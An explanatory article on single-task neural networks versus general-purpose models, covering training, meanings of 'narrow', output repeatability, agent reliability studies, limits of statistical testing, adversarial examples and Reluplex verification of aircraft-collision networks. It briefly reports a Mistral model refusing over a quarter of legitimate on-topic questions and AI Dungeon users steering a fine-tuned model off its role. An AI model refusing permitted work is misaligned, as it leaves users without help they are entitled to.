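# Predictability and flexibility in neural networks trained for a single task

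## Single-task networks and general-purpose models

A single-task network is a neural network trained to compute one function, with fixed kinds of input and output. For example, a network might score chess positions, translate French sentences into English, or estimate tomorrow's demand for electricity. A general-purpose model is a network that is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks its developers never listed. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples.

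Engineers tend to find single-task networks easier to predict and general-purpose models easier to put to new uses. How true this is, and how much each advantage matters, depends a good deal on what people mean by "predictable" and "narrow", and writers on AI use "narrow" in at least four ways. The two kinds of network share most of their machinery, so the discussion begins there.

### A network as an adjustable function

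A postal service might use a small neural network to read handwritten digits in postcodes. In one such network, the input is a greyscale image 28 pixels wide and 28 high, stored as 784 numbers. These numbers go to 100 simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every pixel value by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. Ten output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9, then take weighted sums of those 100 results. The network converts the ten sums, s₀ to s₉, into probabilities using p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j), and the program reports the digit with the highest probability.

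This network has 79,510 adjustable numbers, including the constants. If θ stands for all of these numbers and x for the image, the network is a function f(x; θ). The same code computes a different function when θ changes. Larger networks stack more layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, describes how the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

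Training is the search for a good θ. An engineer collects, say, 60,000 images, each with a label y giving the right digit. The loss for each image is −log p(y), which is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the right digit and grows as that probability shrinks. An algorithm called gradient descent works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times. The labelled examples and the loss take the place of a specification, and nobody writes down what distinguishes a seven from other digits.

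A network with enough weights can memorise those 60,000 images, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Engineers therefore test it on another set, say 10,000 images, that they kept out of training. If the network gets 150 of them wrong, its test error is 1.5 per cent. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this suits single-task networks well because the test repeats the training task on new examples, and a second evaluator with the same data and metric can repeat the test.

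Once the postal service puts the network to work, its engineers normally stop changing the weights. It is then a frozen network, and it gives the same ten numbers for the same image every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. The post can still change, however. Suppose all the training images came from American writers, and the machine now receives continental sevens, with a bar through the stem, and ones with a long upstroke. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network was trained and tested on and those it receives in use. The function is the same, but its error rate may no longer be 1.5 per cent. The function can only output ten probabilities that add up to one, so it does this even for a letter B or a coffee stain. An answer in the correct format can therefore still be wrong.

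### Four meanings of "narrow"

The most common meaning of "narrow" concerns the task. According to a table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the widely used "Levels of AGI" scheme by Morris and colleagues applies the word to systems for a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". The glossary of *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building general AI, uses nearly the same wording, "a specific task or family of tasks", and adds that such a system lacks transfer learning, the carrying over of skill from one task to another. Its examples range from chess programs to voice assistants such as Siri, which suggests that a "family" of tasks can be broad.

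Narrow training data is different from a narrow task, and it is often a defect. A digit reader trained on American handwriting, for example, must read whatever arrives in the post, including digits written in other styles. This mismatch between training data and task leads to distribution shift, so narrow data is a reason to trust a network less.

A network can also be narrow in knowledge, with weights that encode little about the world. The digit reader's weights encode some information about pen strokes but none about cities, prices or people. Training on broader data usually gives a network broader knowledge, though a small network trained on very broad data may retain little of it.

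Last, people call a system narrow when it can affect the world only by giving an answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separate this from the range of tasks a system can do. They grade AI agents on generality, autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy, which is the power to affect an environment. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, gets the lowest grade above zero for generality and a low grade for efficacy, since it can affect nothing outside the game. Its autonomy grade is intermediate because it picks its moves without human oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also observe that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and surroundings people give it. If the digit reader controlled a mail-sorting machine, its errors could send letters to the wrong city, even though its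 79,510 parameters would be unchanged. Someone who examined only the weights could not discover this power, because it comes from the installation.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) offers an alternative definition of narrowness, based on who does the adapting. A system is narrow if a person must adjust it to each new job, however many jobs it can do. By this definition, most general-purpose models are narrow, because writing a prompt counts as human adjustment. The definition may be useful for asking how independently a machine improves, but it doesn't help compare a single-task digit reader with a leading chatbot, because it puts both in the same class.

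### Three ways to get narrow behaviour

The postal service could train a network from scratch, starting with random weights and using only digit images. The network's abilities would come from those images and its own structure, so there would be little basis for off-task competence, the ability to do something other than the task a network was trained for.

A general-purpose model that accepts images can also be fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, usually narrower, set of examples, until it answers every image with a digit. Its behaviour may look the same as that of a network trained only to read digits. Wang and colleagues still count it as general-purpose because, they argue, fine-tuning modifies a working model and leaves in place the internal representation that supported its other tasks. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the earlier ability survives.

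The postal service could also leave the model's weights alone and restrict it from outside with a prompt or an interface, which people often confuse. A prompt is an instruction, placed before each image, to reply with only the digit. It is part of the model's input, and it makes some outputs more likely than others. An interface is ordinary code that passes in only 28-by-28 images and discards any reply other than one of ten characters. The rest of the postal system then gets the same fixed output as it would from the small network, although the model behind the interface could also write essays. The interface prevents malformed answers from reaching the sorting machine, but it doesn't limit what the model could do if a programmer later connected it to something else.

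### Where the distinctions strain

Translation is a single task when defined by its inputs and outputs. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a translation system as a function from strings of characters to strings of characters. Yet a system that translated as well as a human would need to know about people's motives, cultural references, sport, chemistry and much else, and better translation requires more of this knowledge. Drexler therefore distinguishes two ways to restrict what a system can do. Developers can limit its knowledge, which would prevent high-quality translation, or they can let it know a great deal and train it for one task only.

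Drexler's evidence was the neural translation of the time. Google's researchers had trained one network of 278 million parameters (weights and constants) on 12 language pairs, and its performance came reasonably close to that of the best networks built for a single pair. They found that the network encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, and sentences with different meanings well apart. Drexler reads this as a representation of meaning that is largely independent of any one language, so a system that only translated already had knowledge of indefinite scope.

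In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that preceded the report, Drexler (2018) took the example to its limit by describing a translator that knows everything about the world and human beings but is still a mathematical function from one text to another, with nothing one would call an agent in it. The example shows that broad knowledge and a narrow task can coexist. The string-to-string description contributes less to this conclusion than it might appear to, because a chatbot is also a function from strings to strings. Ten possible outputs confine the digit reader tightly, but a string can hold a translation, a computer program or a threat, so it is training that keeps the translator translating. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation in this respect, and he warns that similar knowledge could carry enormous risks if used for unconstrained profit-seeking by autonomous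 corporations.

Language models are hard to classify as single-task networks because they are first trained on one objective but can be used for many tasks. That objective is usually to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The calculation is the same as for the digit reader, but with many thousands of possible tokens in place of ten digits. The network assigns a probability to every possible token, the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Taken literally, this is a network trained to compute one function with fixed kinds of input and output. But the training text contains nearly everything people write, so predicting it well involves many different tasks. Continuing "The French word for cheese is" correctly requires translation, and continuing a page of worked sums correctly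 requires calculation. Wang and colleagues attribute the range of later uses to the internal representation that a network builds up to fill in missing words. Developers then add further stages, such as training on human ratings of whole answers, so today's models are no longer pure predictors of text.

One workable way to distinguish single-task networks from general-purpose models is to ask whether the training loss measures what the user wants. A postal service wants a digit classifier to identify the right digit, which is exactly what its loss measured. Users of a language model almost always want something other than the next token, such as a contract summarised or a bug found, and a low prediction loss is only indirect evidence that they will get it. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that without a specified task there is no obvious target to test against, so evaluators fall back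 on benchmarks of general abilities, whose connection with real jobs is often tenuous.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict the protein's folded shape. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats it as superhuman, meaning more accurate at this task than the most capable scientists, and the "Levels of AGI" table lists it as "Superhuman Narrow AI" beside the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. Bengio and colleagues, however, put its successor, AlphaFold 3, in their table of *general-purpose* AI because developers can adapt models of this type to other work, including predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind and designing certain peptides.

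The same network can reasonably be classified as single-task or general-purpose, because there is no agreed rule for counting tasks. Translating between twelve language pairs could count as one task or twelve, and reading digits could count as one or ten. It is easier to agree on what kind of input and output a network has. A structure predictor may serve many projects in biology, but its output is still a molecular structure, which a chemist can check against experiment.

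A shop's refund chatbot is a clear example of a system with far broader abilities than its job requires. As Bengio and colleagues describe, one company's customer-service chatbot often runs on another company's general-purpose model. Giving the model a narrow job doesn't reduce its knowledge or abilities, and if the chatbot can issue refunds, it can also move money.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a prompt keeps a general-purpose model to a set task. The researchers used written instructions to turn each of 20 openly downloadable models into 21 assistants with set purposes, then asked them 3,351 factual questions outside those purposes. When the questions were asked plainly in English, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 refused 25.47 per cent of them. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 99.91 per cent, but it also refused more than a quarter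 of the questions it should have answered. The largest Qwen-3 model refused 99.32 per cent of the off-topic questions and accepted 99.05 per cent of the on-topic ones.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the spread between their scores matters more than any one score. A prompt can work very well on plain questions when the model is good. Still, every figure is a rate at which a model declined to use an ability it had. The digit reader needs no such measurement for questions about history, because it has no ability to discuss history.

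### Learning and competence

Freezing a network stops it from learning, which people ordinarily expect an intelligent thing to do. Drexler argues that the word "intelligent" describes both the ability to learn and existing competence, which are rarely separate in human life. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert could still solve hard problems, and people would still call the expert intelligent. Software routinely separates learning from competence. Each released version of an AI system can stay fixed while engineers use experience gathered from thousands of running copies to train a new version, which they can then install by download.

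In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a network according to numerical rewards for its behaviour. This is the clearest case of a training signal that the trained system no longer needs. AlphaZero, which Drexler calls superintelligent within the narrow domain of Go, can play a game without further rewards.

He thinks the confusion harms debates about control. Anyone who assumes that competent action involves continuous learning will conclude that a highly capable system must keep changing, and so may become unstable. But if a system can act competently without continuous learning, it can be highly capable while computing a fixed function. This seems right, and it also applies to general-purpose models, whose weights are normally fixed between releases. Bengio and colleagues note, however, that developers keep revising deployed systems by fine-tuning them further and connecting them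 to databases of recent facts, so the systems stay fixed only until the next update.

Fixed weights also do less to make a general-purpose model predictable than they do for the digit reader. A language model takes its instructions through its input, so one user can translate and another can write code with the same weights. Test results from one use may be a poor guide to the other. The error rate that the postal service measured for the digit reader, by contrast, still applies months later, provided the handwriting has stayed the same.

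## Measuring how often a network will be wrong

Engineers can mean several things when they call a neural network predictable. Repeatability means the same input always gives the same output. A known error rate means someone has measured how often the outputs are wrong and has good reason to expect about the same share in use. Foresight means knowing before training what the finished network will be able to do. A network can be predictable in one of these senses without the others. For example, a digit reader that reads every barred seven as a four is perfectly repeatable, but the postal service using it may not know how many letters it misroutes.

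Training a network for one task helps most with measuring its error rate, because the task has agreed right answers and engineers can sample its inputs. It also helps with foresight, mainly by settling which ability the network will have. It helps much less with repeatability, which depends largely on the software that runs the network.

### Same input, same output

A digit reader with fixed weights gives the same output for the same image every time, and it usually takes the same time to process every image. In theory, a language model with fixed weights also gives the same probabilities for the same text every time. Most of the variety that users see comes later, when a program picks the next token at random according to those probabilities.

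A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The program divides every score by the temperature T before it calculates the probabilities, so that p(k) = exp(s_k/T) / Σ exp(s_j/T). As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At T = 0 the program always picks that token, so the variety should disappear.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI developer Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave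 his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause was rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, it calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. When the researchers switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 to 55 seconds with the repeatable version, which the researchers had not put much effort into optimising.

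None of this depends on how many tasks a model can do. A server that processed digit images in batches could introduce the same rounding differences, but they would rarely matter. A tiny change in the ten scores alters the answer only when the top two are almost tied, and the calculation ends once the network has given that answer. A language model feeds each chosen token back in as part of its next input, so one changed token can alter everything that follows. A network that can only translate has the same weakness, because it also writes one token at a time.

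AI agents are language models that work through a job in steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a booking system, so they have many more chances to diverge. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent ran five times on every task, with the temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The 165 GAIA tasks involve open-ended work such as browsing the web and handling files. The other 26 were airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and earlier reviewers had verified their answer keys.

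The consistency score was the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. Every model had low consistency by this measure. A broader reliability score, which also covered rephrased instructions, faulty tools and the agents' own confidence, rose only slightly over two years of releases.

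Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability improved moderately on structured customer-service tasks but hardly at all on open-ended ones, and that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, and that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Both suggestions fit the idea that narrower systems are more repeatable. However, they tested only general-purpose models, and the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty and in other ways, so this is indirect evidence about networks trained for one task.

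An average score can stay steady while individual results keep changing. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted the same 107 operations-research problems three times under identical settings. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 all three times. Of the 34 hardest problems, it solved 11 at least once and 1 all three times. Yet the pass rate varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 6.5 percentage points at any level of difficulty.

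*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for 87 tasks with five repeats each. Of these, 24 passed at least once, and half of those passed every time. Across models tested on the same 50 tasks, the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18 per cent for one model to 46 per cent for another, so consistency depends on the model as well as the task.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of agents operating a desktop computer depended partly on how people had specified the task. A vague request has several reasonable readings, and an agent may choose a different one each time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem on 19 office-style tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, where two runs would call the same tools in the same order but fill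 in different details.

A general-purpose model can be more consistent when it repeats one task, though how much more depends on the model. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the open model Llama-405B had a consistency score of 0.348 when repeating one task and 0.071 across different tasks. Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally consistent in both cases.

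Repeatability is useful even when the answers are wrong. The digit reader misreads the same 150 test images every time, so an engineer can check them for a pattern, such as a bar through the stem. An agent that sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds at the same task is harder to diagnose, and engineers have to run each test several times to measure its error rate.

### What a test can prove

The digit reader's test error of 1.5 per cent came from one set of 10,000 images, and another random set of that size would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of images, which here is about 0.12 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the measured rate, or from roughly 1.3 to 1.7 per cent. That is precise enough for the postal service to plan how many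 clerks it needs to deal with misdirected letters.

A test with no failures is harder to interpret, because the measured error rate is zero and the true one almost certainly isn't. Suppose a network has a probability p of failing on any one input. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

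(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests with no failures, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 tests in a row without a failure would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening.

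*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The difference between this bound and 3/n is negligible for 3,000 tests, but for ten tests the exact bound is 26 per cent and the 3/n rule gives 30 per cent. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators rely on the same rule, so a drug's makers must assume that a side effect that never appears in a trial could still affect up to 3/n of patients.

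The tests must be independent for this to work. Three thousand photographs of one envelope are closer to one test than to 3,000. An engineer who retrains the network on the images it got wrong and then repeats the test also learns little from a clean result, because the network has been trained on the answers it had missed.

By the same rule, demonstrating ten times the reliability takes ten times as many failure-free tests. For equipment that runs continuously, the bound on failures per hour is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single unit.

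*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, makes this argument about ordinary programs. Its example is a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

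Butler and Finelli then examined several ways around the problem, such as running the software faster than real time. This helps when a system receives few inputs. If it gets one a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. It also suits a digit reader, which a computer can run on thousands of images a second. But they point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. To show that the digit reader fails less than once in a billion images, the postal service would need three billion images with reliable labels. A clerk who labelled one every two seconds, without sleeping, would need about 190 years.

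A developer might instead fix errors as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent per input after one repair to under 0.1 per cent after six. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation-style target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. In a neural network, retraining to fix an error on one image also changes weights throughout the network, which can cause an error on another image.

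Voting looks more promising, but networks trained on the same images are likely to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, since none of them will have seen a barred seven. Separately written programs have shown the same problem. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

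Later writers have not solved this problem. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest", and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also treats very high reliability as hard to demonstrate by statistical testing. This difficulty is one reason for interest in worst-case guarantees, which are proofs about every input in a stated set.

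The limit applies equally to single-task and general-purpose systems, but it still allows many useful claims about ordinary work. A postal service can tolerate an error rate of one in a thousand, and labelling the 3,000 envelopes needed to test for that rate is cheap.

### When real inputs differ from the tests

All of this arithmetic assumes that engineers draw their tests from the same inputs that the network will meet in use. Suppose a network has a test error of 1 per cent, but 5 per cent of its real inputs are unlike anything in the test set and it gets every one of those wrong. Its error rate in use is

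0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 0.95% + 5% = 5.95%

This is nearly six times the rate measured in the test. It assumes, harshly, that the network gets every unfamiliar input wrong, but even if it got half of them right, the total would be 3.45 per cent. Ten million more tests from the old source would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise, but they wouldn't measure the error rate on unfamiliar inputs. The network that made no errors in 3,000 tests could also be wrong about 5 per cent of the time if it met the same share of unfamiliar inputs.

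Engineers can check whether the assumption holds for a single-task network. The postal service can take 1,000 envelopes at random from last week's mail, ask two clerks to read the postcodes, and compare their readings with the network's. If the test error of 1 per cent still applies, the network should make about ten mistakes. In the example above it would make about 60, a difference too large to miss. The check works because every input is an image of a digit, the mail is a definite population to sample from, and the clerks nearly always agree on the right answer.

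This lets someone check the assumption, but the assumption may still be false. The sample describes last week's mail, so someone has to repeat the sampling, and field studies of distribution shift are needed to find out how quickly conditions change. A sample of 1,000 will also probably miss a kind of handwriting that appears on one in 10,000 envelopes.

A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable population of inputs. Its users ask for recipes, legal advice and computer programs, and their requests change as they learn what it can do. A random sample of last month's prompts might contain nothing like the question a user asks next. Many prompts, such as a request for a better opening paragraph, also have no agreed right answer. The developer can calculate an average error rate over the sample, but it may differ from the rate for any one user's tasks.

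A company that uses a general-purpose model for one fixed job can recover much of the advantage by restricting the inputs, collecting them and measuring the errors, as the postal service does. But it also needs to repeat the runs. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) describes a trial of twelve language models on one such task, automating part of the assessment work in medical education. Most models were highly accurate whenever they finished the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed completely on another. Testing those models only once could therefore have given an accuracy close to 100 per cent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeating runs for this reason and setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts.

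People who use a chatbot for many jobs often rely on the rougher assumption that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They used addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They phrased each question in 15 ways and rated its difficulty according to people's expectations.

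The models made more errors on harder questions on average, so human intuition about difficulty was some help in predicting errors. But there was almost no range of easy questions that the models reliably got right. No LLaMA model reached 60 per cent on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly at medium and high difficulty. The clearest exception was GPT-4's nearly perfect performance on the easier science questions. Newer models were less sensitive to phrasing, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty.

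The newer models also refused or dodged far fewer questions, often giving wrong answers instead. This is worse for users, who at least know to look elsewhere after a refusal. In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the models' answers, and they often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard.

These results come from models that are now several generations old, and the study left out systems that use external tools or extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues list another limitation, which will probably also affect studies of newer models. They didn't know how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use, and without those frequencies nobody can turn a set of test scores into an error rate for actual users.

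Researchers have since found better ways to predict whether a general-purpose model will succeed on a particular question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that ordinary benchmark scores predict single cases poorly. It rates each task by how much the task demands of several general abilities, and uses those ratings to train a separate predictor of success. The predictor worked well even on tasks and benchmarks it was not trained on. Unlike an overall score, its predictions can give a company useful information about how a model will do on a new job, though the company would still want to test the model on the job itself.

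A model's confidence could also help people decide which answers to check. The postal service can already use the digit reader's probabilities this way, for example by sending a clerk every image whose most likely digit has a probability below 95 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues had their agents rate their confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that when they gave a rating of 80 per cent, they succeeded closer to 80 per cent of the time. Their ratings also generally became better at distinguishing successes from failures in customer service, but not noticeably on the open-ended tasks, and some of the newest models were worse in this respect.

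### Knowing abilities before training

Developers of large language models can forecast a model's loss very well. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes how the loss falls as developers increase a model's size, data and training time together. The relationship is a power law, roughly L = aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants. It appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and it held over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model from a series of cheap ones.

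The loss, however, is an average over all the text in the data, and any one ability contributes very little to it. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a single ability to predicting one day's weather, which is harder than predicting a season's. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. A model with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent right, which nobody would have expected from the small models alone.

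Part of that jump may come from the way researchers score addition, which counts an answer only if every digit is correct. A model with a 20 per cent chance of getting each of three digits right gets the whole answer right less than 1 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent per digit, it gets about 80 per cent of answers right. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden new skill. Even if this explains part of the jump, a developer trying to predict whether the next model could add would have needed to think of measuring single digits beforehand.

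The developer of a single-task network has already chosen its ability, and the loss measures that ability directly, which leaves the question of how good the network will be. Ganguli and colleagues note that researchers first saw smooth improvement with size in tasks such as machine translation and speech recognition, so developers can sometimes use small networks to forecast the performance of large ones on a single task too. These forecasts are not always reliable. The same paper cites research on networks that learn to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, where changing only the random starting point gave very different results. Even though each network had one narrow task, its developers couldn't predict how well a given training run would turn out.

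The larger difference is in abilities that nobody chose. Ganguli and colleagues found that language models became better at recommending products or films as they grew, with hardly any explicit training data for that task. They argue that developers may not know about most of a model's abilities even after training it, because an ability can go unnoticed until someone types the right input.

The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The makers could have accurately measured how often the game told a bad fantasy story, but that figure would not have covered those other conversations.

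## Proofs and failures on worst-case inputs

The digit reader's test error of 1.5 per cent is an average over the test images, and it gives almost no information about the image on which the network does worst. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey. That number has 1,889 digits, and the postal service tested 10,000 images.

The average error weights each input by how often it turns up. If P(x) is the probability of meeting image x, and wrong(x) is 1 when the network misreads it and 0 otherwise, the average error is Σ P(x) · wrong(x). The worst case over a set of images S is the maximum of wrong(x) for x in S, which doesn't depend on P(x). A misread image that turns up once in a billion letters adds almost nothing to the average, but someone who knows about it can print it on every envelope they send.

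An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. The arithmetic inside one neuron helps explain why such small changes can matter. Suppose a neuron in the digit reader has positive and negative weights, each about 0.05 in magnitude, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker raises each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change raises the neuron's total, which increases by 784 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.39. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by √784 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.014. The attack moves the total 28 times as far with changes of the same size, so a test with random noise is a poor guide to how the network handles a deliberate attack.

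Some of the strongest and weakest results on worst-case inputs come from single-task networks. Researchers have proved that certain small networks behave correctly on every input in a large set. They have also built programs that beat a superhuman Go program but lose to amateurs.

### Proving a property of an aircraft network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers first developed it as a table that matched sensor readings to advice. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics. They then trained a prototype set of 45 small neural networks that could replace the table and took up less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks.

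Each network takes five numbers:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- v_own, the drone's speed
- v_int, the intruder's speed

Each network outputs a score for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The engineers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, and about 13,000 parameters.

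One property that an engineer would want is that the system never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the set of inputs is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and for every input in that set, the scores y must satisfy

min(y_weak left, y_strong left, y_weak right, y_strong right) < y_clear

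An earlier certification effort tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. As Katz and colleagues point out, no number of simulations can rule out a failure on an input between those tested.

Their program, Reluplex, looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in the set for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. Nearly everything in this search is linear. The limits on the inputs and the comparison of scores are linear inequalities, and each neuron's weighted sum is a linear equation. Engineers have long solved linear problems with the simplex method, which either finds a point that satisfies all the equations and inequalities or shows that there isn't one.

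The exception is the step at which a neuron replaces a negative total with zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write it as h = max(0, z). It has a bend at zero, but it consists of two straight pieces:

either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0

If the solver assumes one of these cases for every neuron, the network becomes linear and the simplex method can handle it. The solver then has to go back and try the other cases.

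A network with one input x and two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and let the output be y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Bounding each neuron separately is quick, but it only proves that y ≤ 2, because each neuron can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Splitting the inputs into two cases proves that y ≤ 1. If x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

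Two neurons have four combinations of cases, and n neurons have 2ⁿ. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any puzzle of a type called 3-SAT into a ReLU network. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all those puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists doubt any program can do.

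Particular networks can still be much easier than the worst one. In the small example, if x ran only from 0.2 to 1, the second neuron would always output zero and there would be nothing to split. Reluplex keeps tightening the bounds on each neuron's total, and each time the bounds keep a total on one side of zero, the number of combinations left is halved. It also delays splitting by leaving a neuron's z and h mismatched for a while, repairing them as it goes, and splitting that neuron only after five repairs. The researchers often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others.

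They tested ten properties. Reluplex proved the one about an oncoming aircraft on all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours in total, using 52,080 splits. It also proved a similar property, about a slower aircraft flying away straight ahead, on the same 42. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this on 41 networks in nearly 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Six other properties each applied to only one network. Reluplex proved four of them, refuted one and ran out of time on one.

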